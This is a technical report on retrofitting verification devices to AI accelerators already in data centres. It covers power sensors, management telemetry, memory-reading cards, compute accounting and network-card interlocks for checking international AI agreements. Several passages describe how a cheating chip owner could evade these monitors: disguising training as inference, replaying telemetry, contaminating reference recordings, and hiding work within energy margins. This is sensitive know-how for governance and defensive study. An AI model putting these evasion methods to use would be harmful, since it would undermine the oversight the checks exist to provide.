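# Retrofitting external verification modules onto AI accelerators already in use

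## The deployed chips and what they lack

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the bulk of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a familiar example, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have their own. Developers of the largest models run thousands of these chips together for months, so the chips are an obvious place to check whether a company or government is keeping an agreement about AI. Retrofitting an external verification module means attaching a separate device to accelerators already in use, or to the servers and cables around them. An outside party could use the device to measure what the chips do, or to permit or refuse their use.

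Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check that their rivals are limiting theirs. Arms control has long faced the same problem. The party that claims to comply is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. In the hardest case, the two are rival governments that will not take each other's word or rely on each other's chips, and the prover will also want to keep its models and data secret from the verifier.

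A chip designer who knew of such an agreement in advance could build the chip to help with the checking. The accelerators now in data centres are legacy chips, meaning that their makers produced them before any verification requirement existed and gave them no features for one. The term covers chips made last month as well as those from 2022.

### Inside an eight-chip server

Most H100s in data centres run in servers of eight. Nvidia sells a complete server, the DGX H100. It also sells the core of that server, a board with the eight accelerators, to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build the rest of the server around it. Both kinds of server have much the same layout.

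Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it. Each H100 sits on a module, a small card that also holds the circuits supplying it with up to 700 watts. The processor shares a package with 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked a few millimetres away. SK Hynix is a leading supplier of this memory, which holds the model's parameters and the data in use. The processor can read it at more than 3 terabytes a second. This traffic never leaves the package, so it crosses no cable or connector where another device could intercept it.

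The eight modules plug into a large Nvidia circuit board called the baseboard. Four switch chips on the board connect the accelerators through NVLink, Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection, so that any two can exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second, 450 in each direction. Accelerators that share the work of one model use these links constantly to pass intermediate results. In the usual eight-chip server, the links are copper tracks inside the baseboard, so there is no cable to unplug.

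Everything else reaches the accelerators through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for add-in cards in ordinary computers. Each H100 has one PCIe link, which carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Switch chips from companies such as Broadcom connect these links to the host processors, storage drives and network cards. Because PCIe is an industry standard, a third party can make a card that fits a free slot without Nvidia's help, though fitting the slot doesn't determine what the card could observe.

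The host processors, usually two from Intel or AMD, run the operating system and Nvidia's driver, which submits work to the accelerators. The server's owner controls all of this software, so anyone who relies on a log from the host has to trust the owner.

Network cards connect the server, through cables and optical fibres, to switches that join hundreds or thousands of servers into a cluster. A typical design has one card per accelerator, often Nvidia's ConnectX-7, which can carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second in each direction. This is about a ninth of what the accelerator can exchange over NVLink. Data can also pass directly between an accelerator and its network card over PCIe, bypassing the host's memory, so software on the host may never handle it.

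The last component is the management controller, a small separate computer inside the server, commonly on a chip from the Taiwanese firm ASPEED. Operators use it to switch the server on and off remotely, read temperatures and power draw, and install firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's hardware. Its readings show whether the accelerators are busy, but not what they are computing.

### A system built for the purpose

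The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most developed proposal for accelerators that could support an agreement, but nobody sells accelerators that contain it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out the engineering options in *Part II* of a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British public agency that funds speculative research.

One of the design's two components, the guarantee processor, is a small computer that monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules. It needs access to the workload's data, and an accurate clock because some rules concern time. It must run general-purpose code because nobody knows yet which rules an agreement will contain. It also needs enough control over the accelerator to block its use when a workload breaks a rule. A large training run uses many accelerators, so their guarantee processors must exchange messages over encrypted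 and authenticated links to check the whole run. Petrie and Aarne work through one such rule in detail, a count of the arithmetic operations in a training run across many chips.

The secure enclosure physically protects this hardware. Without it, an owner could bypass the guarantee processor, feed it false signals, or extract its secret keys to forge its reports.

Much of the design serves the prover's interests as well as the verifier's. The checks run automatically inside the hardware, so the developer does not have to show model details to an auditor. The design is open source, so each side can look for backdoors. New rules take effect only if enough parties on a preset list approve them. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would bear a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulation demanded it, and 20% if the idea had high-level backing.

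They also compare four ways to add these functions to an accelerator. Building the guarantee processor into the chip itself gives the best security and the best access to data. Signals that stay inside a chip are hard to alter, and because the two are manufactured as one piece, smugglers cannot divert chips before the guarantee processor is added. But integration needs the manufacturer's help and probably years of preparation, and it cannot be applied to chips that already exist. Retrofitted hardware avoids the wait but is easier to detach. Changes to firmware or ordinary software are the quickest, but they depend on the security the chip already has.

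### What a legacy chip lacks

Installing a guarantee processor beside an ordinary H100 would not change how the H100 runs. The H100 has no function for sending such a processor a record of its work or for waiting for the processor's permission. It starts when the server has power and the driver loads, and it runs whatever the host submits.

The deployed chips lack built-in support for an external verification module. This support would have two parts, which engineers could build separately. The chip could report its work to the module, and it could require the module's approval to run. The second part usually takes the form of a pairing, a cryptographic link between one chip and one module. A paired chip works at full capacity only while it keeps receiving fresh approvals, which only its own module can sign. Without a pairing, a module has to control the chip physically, for instance by sitting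 on a link that the chip's data must cross.

The H100 has security features that Nvidia built for itself and its customers. At start-up it performs secure boot, a check that lets it run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, and it has a confidential-computing mode that shields a customer's data from the owner of the server. A tenant who rents an H100 can use these features to confirm that the machine is genuine and unaltered. But an attestation of the firmware does not show whether the chip spent the last month training a model that a treaty forbids, which is what a treaty inspector wants to know.

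Baker and colleagues still count on-chip features as one of six possible layers of verification, and the one that could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. They also see severe obstacles: a state may distrust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may have to be retired. For existing hardware, they look to two layers of external devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors, which measure quantities such as power use. The remaining three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think a determined state could probably get around both the on-chip and the external layers until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially.

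### Checking past use and gating future use

An external module can verify past use, establishing what a set of chips has done, or it can gate future use, preventing a chip from working unless some condition holds. These two purposes have very different hardware requirements.

Petrie and Aarne show that a tamper-evident enclosure, which nobody can open without leaving a trace for an inspector to find, is enough to verify past use. Because a trace does not stop an attack, a guarantee about future use requires an enclosure that detects the attack and permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets past the guarantee logic or extracts the keys.

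Which of the two a verifier needs depends on the kind of adversary it expects. A covert adversary must stay hidden because it wants the benefits of both breaking the agreement and appearing to keep it, while an overt adversary does not mind discovery. If a government announced that it was leaving the agreement and sent technicians to cut the modules off its servers, tamper-evident seals would show the damage but would not stop it from training a new model on the accelerators that afternoon.

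Most proposals for verification between states assume a covert adversary, and the assumption makes the task far easier. The verifier does not have to make cheating impossible. It only has to make cheating a bad bet, which in its simplest form means

d × C > G

where d is the probability of detection, C is what discovery would cost the cheat and G is what the cheat stands to gain. If discovery would cost twenty times the gain, any detection probability above 5% is enough to deter.

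The assumption is weaker than it looks for both G and C. If a government believed that a few months of secret training would give it a decisive military advantage, no penalty that other states could credibly threaten might be enough to outweigh G. The value of C depends on discovery proving that the prover cheated. In a fleet of millions of chips, seals crack and records fail to match for innocent reasons every day, and a prover who can blame a clumsy technician or a software bug faces much less than the full penalty. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a procedure for telling faults from fraud, because no module can provide one.

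On legacy chips, gating is especially hard compared with verification. A device that only observes can contribute to verification without the chip's cooperation. Gating requires either a pairing, which legacy chips lack, or physical control of something the chip needs to work, such as its power supply or data links.

### Random sampling

A verifier can learn a good deal about a whole fleet by examining a small part of it, because a covert adversary has to get past every check and the verifier needs to succeed only once.

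Suppose a fraction p of all items is in violation. The items might be servers, seals or stretches of recorded work. The verifier picks n of them at random. Each pick misses the violations with probability 1 − p, and all n picks miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of items are in violation, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one violation. For any small violation rate p, the verifier needs roughly 3/p checks to reach 95%, so a rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 checks.

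The formula does not include fleet size, so three hundred checks give the same confidence for a million servers as for ten thousand if the violating share is the same. However, a cheat usually needs a certain number of chips rather than a certain share, which is harder to detect in a larger fleet. Ten thousand misused chips are 1% of a fleet of one million but only 0.2% of a fleet of five million, where the verifier would need about 1,500 checks for the same confidence.

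The calculation also depends on conditions that a prover will try to break. The selection has to be random, and the prover must not learn it in time to hide a violation. Each check also has to detect any violation that is present. If inspectors notice only half of the violations they look at, 300 checks at a 1% violation rate find at least one about 78% of the time instead of 95%. Finally, the list from which the verifier draws has to be complete, because a server missing from it can't be selected, however large n is. A module can therefore help only with chips that have already been found. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the declared use of known ones.

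### The size and ownership of the fleet

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset is the fullest public count of deployed AI chips. It draws on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it measures chips in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

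Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use, about 16 million of these were in operation. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold over a year. A Russian trade-press account of the same estimates, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. If the growth rate was constant over that year, the 20 million of December 2025 had become about 32 million by the middle of 2026. Half of the mid-2026 total came from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100's.

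These totals are rough because most of the ranges for chip numbers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the count does not subtract chips that owners have retired. H100-equivalents also measure computing power, not the number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined power at 2 million H100-equivalents, while older and smaller chips count for less than one each. Fitting a module to every accelerator would therefore involve many millions of devices, and possibly tens of millions, but the estimates are too rough to give more than an order of magnitude.

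Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, and that its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of those. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's stock, but a retrofit that fits only Nvidia's boards would leave out close to a fifth of it in Google's TPUs alone.

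The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies, so a verifier who wanted to open a server would often need the cloud company's consent and would expose the secrets of the company renting it. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

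Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, including Huawei's Ascend chips. China's share is larger when chips are counted by location. Epoch AI reports that since 2022 about 10% of AI computing power has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be a large part of what China has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. Sellers' records list those chips under other buyers, often in other countries, so a random sample drawn from a list of China's legal purchases would never include one.

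## Sensors and plug-in cards on an unmodified server

If a verifier can locate the accelerators, the quickest retrofit is to have a technician add a device without changing the chip or its firmware. The device either measures the server from outside or plugs into an existing connector. The main options are a power supply sensor, a replacement management controller, and a card in a free PCIe slot. The sensor reveals the least about the workload, but its signal doesn't pass through anything the owner programs. The other two devices could reveal more, but only if the owner's hardware sends them accurate data.

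### A sensor on the power supply

Each operation in a chip uses energy, so the current an accelerator draws rises and falls with its work. Training produces a distinctive pattern. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), the chip calculates how every parameter should change (the backward pass), and an optimiser update applies the changes. The update spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so power dips briefly. Inference, which means running a finished model, involves only forward passes.

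A Rogowski coil can record this pattern without electrical contact. It is a flexible loop that a technician closes around a power cable, where it picks up the magnetic field of the changing current. The coil does not respond to steady current, so it can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but measuring how much energy the chip has used requires a power meter.

The owner controls the accelerator's software but not the path from the power cable to the sensor's coil. The owner can mislead the sensor only by reshaping the workload, tampering with the probe or supplying power by another route. The verifier therefore has to physically secure the probe and the wiring. According to Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

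Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution and adds the guarantee processor outside the accelerator. They value power readings because these are hard for an owner to falsify without physical changes, and because a verifier can compare them with other records. The evidence on how well power readings identify a workload comes from separate experiments.

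### Telling training from inference

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100 with more memory. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million readings a second. The traces covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI and 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, first separated AI work from other workloads and then training from inference. It reached 97% accuracy on models absent from its examples. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy hardly changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a deployed sensor could use much slower recording equipment.

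They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference: splitting the optimiser update into pieces, slowing the training down, mixing real training steps with decoy inference, and mixing decoy inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of training that changes only a small set of parameters. Training speed fell by 28% to 69%, depending on the disguise and the model.

They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised traces except with diluted LoRA, where it caught between 48% and 88%. An extra rule that looks for the optimiser's dip in power raised this to at least 98%. However, they wrote that rule with diluted LoRA in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well detection would work on a new disguise. LoRA also limits the owner, who can use it to adapt an existing model but not to retrain all of its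 parameters freely.

The probe also has to fit the server. The H200 in this experiment was an NVL card, which draws most of its current through its own cable. The accelerators in the usual eight-chip H100 server draw power through the baseboard and have no individual cables. A probe there would have to go around a feed shared by several accelerators, and the experiment covered only one chip at a time.

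### Comparing the signal with declared work

A classifier of this kind has to learn from examples of cheating, so an owner can look for a disguise that the examples missed. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the reverse approach, also on an H200 NVL, in which the verifier records only the work the owner has declared and later flags anything that looks different. Hidden training then has to closely resemble the declared work, which is harder than not looking like training.

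Kimpson recorded current for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Software split the recording into five-second windows and scored each by how much it differed from earlier recordings of declared work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every category of disguised training, including training run as a second process alongside inference on the same chip.

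On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that counted towards the result, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

These results depend on clean reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the owner's chips while the owner controls the work. A little training mixed into the recordings is enough to ruin them. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 340 windows (about 28 minutes) of recording. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training raised the threshold so far that the monitor completely missed the hardest case of hidden training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem. Running known training as a test might not reveal the problem either, because ordinary training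 still triggered the contaminated monitor more than 99% of the time. To reveal it, the test workload has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training does.

The reference also has to be broad. When Kimpson built one from a few minutes of text generation on a single day, it flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Every declared workload needs its own recordings, and a cloud company that serves many models under changing demand would need far more of them than this experiment used.

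Classifiers have this problem too. Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on the new recordings, which came from the same type of chip. One labelled all of the prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. Differences in recording equipment may explain part of these errors, but a verifier would face such differences as well.

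An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work did not match the declaration. Computing unrelated to AI, for example, kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This figure is very rough because it extrapolates from a single alarm, but it suggests that the false-alarm rate would have to fall by several orders of magnitude before inspectors could investigate every alarm.

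The module would probably have to analyse the signal locally because of the volume of data. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 readings a second of 16 bits each, or 0.4 megabytes a second for one chip and 40 gigabytes a second for 100,000 chips. Local analysis would also help protect the prover's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point to attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks, and even users' text.

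### One meter for a whole site

A verifier could meter the site's power supply instead of fitting a probe to every chip. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators compute together and then exchange results together, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

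They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the software. In its strongest form, this concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the software caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, a model trained this way needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality.

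The power traces all came from a mathematical model, and some of its assumptions favour the verifier. In the standard set-up, the model assumes that the power supplies and any energy storage between the chips and the meter pass the rhythm on unchanged. Real equipment could weaken it, and a filter at the right frequency would remove it. The model also assumes that the main workload uses 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The main results therefore describe a site that has switched from inference to training, which is much easier to detect than a site that has set aside a tenth of its chips for a secret run. Kimpson and colleagues add that other workloads with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

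### The management controller

The management controller already collects power and temperature readings, so a verifier could use it instead of attaching probes. In many servers the controller is a fixed part of the motherboard, while in others it is on a replaceable card built to an industry standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM).

Petrie and Aarne consider this card one of the simpler places to put a verifier's module. An operator can swap it without replacing the motherboard, and the accelerators' performance depends on it much less than on the network cards. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized system of 72 Blackwell accelerators, uses a slightly smaller card with the same electrical connections. A module designed for the standard card could therefore keep its electrical design but would need a different shape to fit an NVL72.

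A single reading from a controller shows only how busy a chip is, but a long series can indicate what it is doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) showed this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using readings from Nvidia's monitoring software. They recorded nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. A classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

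They also tested the classifier against 20 families of disguise, leaving each family out of its training examples in turn. Average accuracy was 92%, but detection of the hardest disguise fell to 43%. Classifiers trained on one type of data-centre chip stayed above 90% on other types, which would matter in a fleet with chips of different ages.

These figures are similar to those for the current probe, but a verifier has less reason to trust the readings behind them. The accelerator produces its own readings, and software the owner controls passes them on. An owner could replay an hour of readings from permitted inference while the chip trained a model, and no improvement to the classifier would reveal this. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that, to work against the hardware's owner, their method needs a hardware mechanism that stops the owner from altering readings or inserting false ones, but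 legacy chips have no such mechanism.

Replacing the management controller with a verifier's card would protect only the last part of the readings' path, because they would still come from sensors on the owner's board. Petrie and Aarne note that the card sits away from the main data path, which makes its inputs easier to fake. A verifier could compare the readings with those from an external meter, so that the owner would have to falsify both consistently. Rahman and Tajdari made a simple comparison of this kind on a desktop computer, checking the reported power against a smart plug's readings for 49 workloads.

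### A card that reads accelerator memory

A card in a free PCIe slot could reveal far more. Nvidia supports direct memory access by third-party devices, which lets a card read an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory without copying the data through the host's memory. The card could take snapshots of the model and the data in use, compare them with the owner's description of the model, and repeat a small sample of the calculations. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of accelerators in an NVL72 has eight slots for PCIe storage drives, some of which may be free.

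The speed of the link limits how complete a snapshot can be. At 64 gigabytes a second, copying an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take at least 1.25 seconds. In that time the H100 could read its entire memory more than 45 times, so the first part of the copy could be out of date before the last part arrived. The copying would also compete with the accelerator's own traffic on the link.

Reading small random portions would reduce both problems, but the card would need a record of what each portion should contain. Petrie and Aarne propose that the host or the accelerator announce how each block of memory will change, so that a guarantee processor can recompute a sample and compare the results. They estimate that developing a language for these announcements and a system to check them would take about 20 person-years.

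A plug-in card's data pass through more of the owner's equipment than a power sensor's do. A read passes through PCIe switches, and the card relies on the host's driver to make the memory available. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to fake the replies. The card would then receive the contents of a permitted workload while the accelerator ran a different one.

Another obstacle is the H100's confidential-computing mode, which blocked direct memory access by third-party devices in the version that Petrie and Aarne described in April 2025. They thought Nvidia might have to change this anyway, to let confidential workloads run efficiently across several servers.

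Under the 2025 design, the verifier's card can read nothing while the mode is on. Turning the mode off gives the card access to the model, and a company that rents the server loses its protection against the cloud provider. A prover would want strong evidence that the card could release only the agreed results.

### Compute accounting

Sensors can also support compute accounting, which tests whether the work an owner has declared accounts for everything the chips have done. This check does not depend on recognising hidden work. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters or other analogue sensors to estimate the chips' total work.

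The owner first declares the work that a set of chips did over some period. The verifier confirms that this work really ran, for instance by re-executing a sample of it on trusted machines. Without that step, the owner could declare work that never took place and spend its energy on something else. The verifier then calculates how much energy the declared work should have used and subtracts this from the meter reading:

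residual = E − (r × C + E₀)

Here E is the measured energy, C is the number of declared operations, r is the expected energy per operation, and E₀ is the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. A residual larger than the margin of error suggests undeclared work.

If the verifier can account for the total to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site could go unexplained. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, over 56 days. Five thousand H800s could supply as much chip time in 23 days. A 5% margin would stop an owner from diverting most of a large site, but it could not rule out a training run the size of V3's.

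This example assumes that a hidden operation uses as much energy as a declared one, which can be far from true. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and found that the operations using the most energy used about 25 times as much as those using the least. Most of the difference came from the number format, because arithmetic on 8-bit numbers takes much less energy than arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Changing the values of the numbers also altered energy use by a factor of almost two, with zeros among the values that used the least because they make fewer transistors switch.

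A power meter does not show any of these choices. An owner can run the declared work cheaply while the verifier has to allow for a more expensive version of it. The owner can also keep the overhead low and use the energy saved for hidden work in the cheapest available format. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy reading allows hidden work of up to

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b

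as a fraction of that capacity. In this formula, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and b is the allowance for uncertain overhead. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which limits it to

(1 − h) × γ

where γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. The smaller of the two results is the limit.

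For declared work in a 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden 8-bit operations could use as little as 0.51 picojoules, and b came to about 0.26. The A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit as for 16-bit operations, so γ is 2. In the worst case for the verifier, h is 0.42, and hidden work could reach (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16 times the number of operations the chip could perform in the whole period in its declared format.

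The upper limit of 116% is perhaps beyond any real workload, because it combines the lowest overhead with the declared and hidden work that use the least energy. But the researchers constructed runs in which hidden work worth 41% of the chip's capacity passed the energy check, so the worst case for this chip is between 41% and 116%.

They also calculated how the upper limit would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row of the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

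| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution, to within 0.05 picojoules per operation | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two transformer workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

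The second row requires the verifier to observe the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet do. Energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with clock speed, and a power meter measures neither. Without the clock speed, re-execution leaves the limit at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to measure the clock speed, because a circuit radiates at the frequency at which it switches. Kimpson and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

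The verifier could instead assume that any hidden work is training in a 16-bit format, which lowers the first figure to 0.66 and the second to 0.23. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because nobody can train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. The assumption is less safe for the H100, which also supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format DeepSeek used for much of V3's training.

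Only the last row comes close to the 5% margin in the example, and a real site would add further uncertainty. The measurements came from the energy counter inside the A100, whereas an external meter would also record power supply losses and the energy used for cooling. The researchers have not extended the calculation to many chips, where an owner could distribute the declared work to hide as much undeclared work as possible. On present evidence, compute accounting with power meters alone could expose crude cheating but could not rule out a hidden training run at a large site.

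### Why an attached module can only report

All of these devices observe the accelerator without controlling it. A current probe takes measurements from outside the circuit, a management card collects readings, and a memory card copies data. A legacy chip does not need approval from any of them to run, so it continues at full speed if the owner unplugs a module, and the verifier learns only that the reports have stopped. An agreement would have to specify how quickly the owner must explain the gap and what happens if the explanation is inadequate.

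The one crude exception is to cut the power. A management controller or a switch on the power supply could do this, but it would also stop permitted work and would last only until the owner restored power.

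## Network cards and taps on data links

A large AI workload depends on a constant exchange of data between accelerators, and its instructions and results usually travel over a network. A verifier's device on one of these links could record the traffic, and some designs could also block it. The verifier can replace the server's network card with the device, or leave the server alone and tap the cables that connect it to other machines.

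### Replacing the network card

Petrie and Aarne define an interlock as a component that all data entering and leaving an accelerator has to pass through. An interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its designers need less information from the chip's maker and can adapt it to other chips more quickly. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place to build an interlock in existing servers.

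The network card handles the traffic that reveals a large training run. Each accelerator in such a run appears, on its own, to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, but the traffic between accelerators shows which ones are working on the same model. This traffic includes the gradients, the parameter changes from each backward pass, which the chips have to combine. The card could also read the accelerators' memory, as a plug-in card would, and compare the contents with the data it has forwarded.

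To block unapproved use, the card would encrypt everything it sends and control who receives the keys. Before a job starts, the owner declares which devices will send data to which others. Each card lists its recipients and asks an outside authority for permission to send to them. The authority replies with a certificate and the recipients' public keys. The card generates a random session key and uses it to encrypt the data. It also encrypts a copy of the session key with each approved recipient's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt that copy. A server that the authority has not approved never receives a session key, so it cannot take part in the job.

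An authority could use this procedure to limit the number of chips in a training run, its bandwidth, or its duration. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version without an authority, in which the cards look up public keys in a local table. In both versions, a card uses the same session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. A thief who extracted the keys from one card could therefore read or forge the traffic of every card that sends data to it. As a partial remedy, each card could occasionally sign a record of its past transmissions with its private key.

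Encryption should take little computation. Petrie and Aarne's order-of-magnitude estimate is that encrypting all of an H100's PCIe traffic would take about 0.5% as much computation as the chip can perform. Many network cards already contain encryption circuits, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 can process 800 gigabits a second. Network switches that add up gradients in transit between servers are harder to accommodate. They would have to decrypt the data first, so they would need their own verification hardware and keys.

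Petrie and Aarne think third parties might be able to build such a card, because the network card is a separate component that an operator can swap. Amazon already fits its own network cards to its NVL72 systems. Its Nitro cards also isolate customers' virtual machines from one another, which shows that a network card can serve as a security boundary. A card is also typically simpler than a host processor, so it gives an attacker fewer openings. But the large cloud companies may resist, because they have their own methods and hardware for setting up clusters and encrypting traffic. Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing these would be possible but costly. The verifier would also have to upgrade its card as networks became faster.

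The network card in an ordinary H100 server does not qualify as an interlock, because instructions from the host, data from the storage drives and all NVLink traffic bypass it. The card controls only what enters and leaves the server through its own port. To make it the only way in, a verifier would have to seal the server and close the other openings, including the drive bays and the management controller's network port.

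The owner could also replace the card with an ordinary one, since an H100 works with any compatible card. But a server with an ordinary card could not exchange data with servers that still had the verifier's card, so the owner would have to replace many of them. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3. To assemble that many at a site with 100,000, the owner would have to replace about 2% of the cards. By the sampling formula, 150 random inspections would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one replacement.

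### How much traffic the card misses

Only a small part of an H100's traffic passes through its network card. The table gives peak rates that combine both directions, which for memory means reads and writes.

| Path | Peak rate (gigabytes per second) | Multiple of the network card's rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | about 3,000 | 30 |
| NVLink | 900 | 9 |
| PCIe | 128 | 1.3 |
| Network card (ConnectX-7) | 100 | 1 |

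An H100 can exchange up to 1,028 gigabytes a second with other devices, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. Data going to the network card also crosses the PCIe link, so it is already counted in the 128. At most 100 gigabytes a second, or about 10% of the total, can pass through the card. The share falls to about 2.5% if memory traffic is included.

The missing traffic matters more for some violations than for others. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to run a model with several hundred billion parameters without using the network. But a single server is far too slow to train a frontier model. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 115,000 chip-days, or 39 years on eight comparable chips. An owner who wants to train such a model within months has to connect many servers, and their traffic would pass through the cards.

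Baker and colleagues doubt that taps this far from the chip would be enough alone. To intercept everything that accelerators send each other, engineers would have to redesign or modify the hardware beside the chip, including the proprietary NVLink. Network links are easier to tap because they are slower and have more open specifications, but taps there would cover less of the traffic and might only supplement re-execution. Baker and colleagues add that even with data from every accelerator, nobody has solved the problem of proving that a cluster ran only the declared code.

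Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, considers two ways to tap the copper links closer to the chip. The maker of a switch chip could add an output that copies a sample of the traffic, though only Nvidia could do this for NVLink. Engineers could also insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up and resends a fast electrical signal, and copy the traffic there. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds of delay each, and their makers would have to add an output for the copied traffic. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Neither suits an H100 server already in use, because its switch chips are already built and its NVLink connections run inside the baseboard.

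### Tapping an optical fibre

The longer links in a data centre use optical fibre, which is easier to tap than copper. A splitter can serve as the tap. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some light crosses from one to the other. Both outputs carry the same data at lower brightness. The splitter contains no electronics or software, so each party can inspect it under a microscope.

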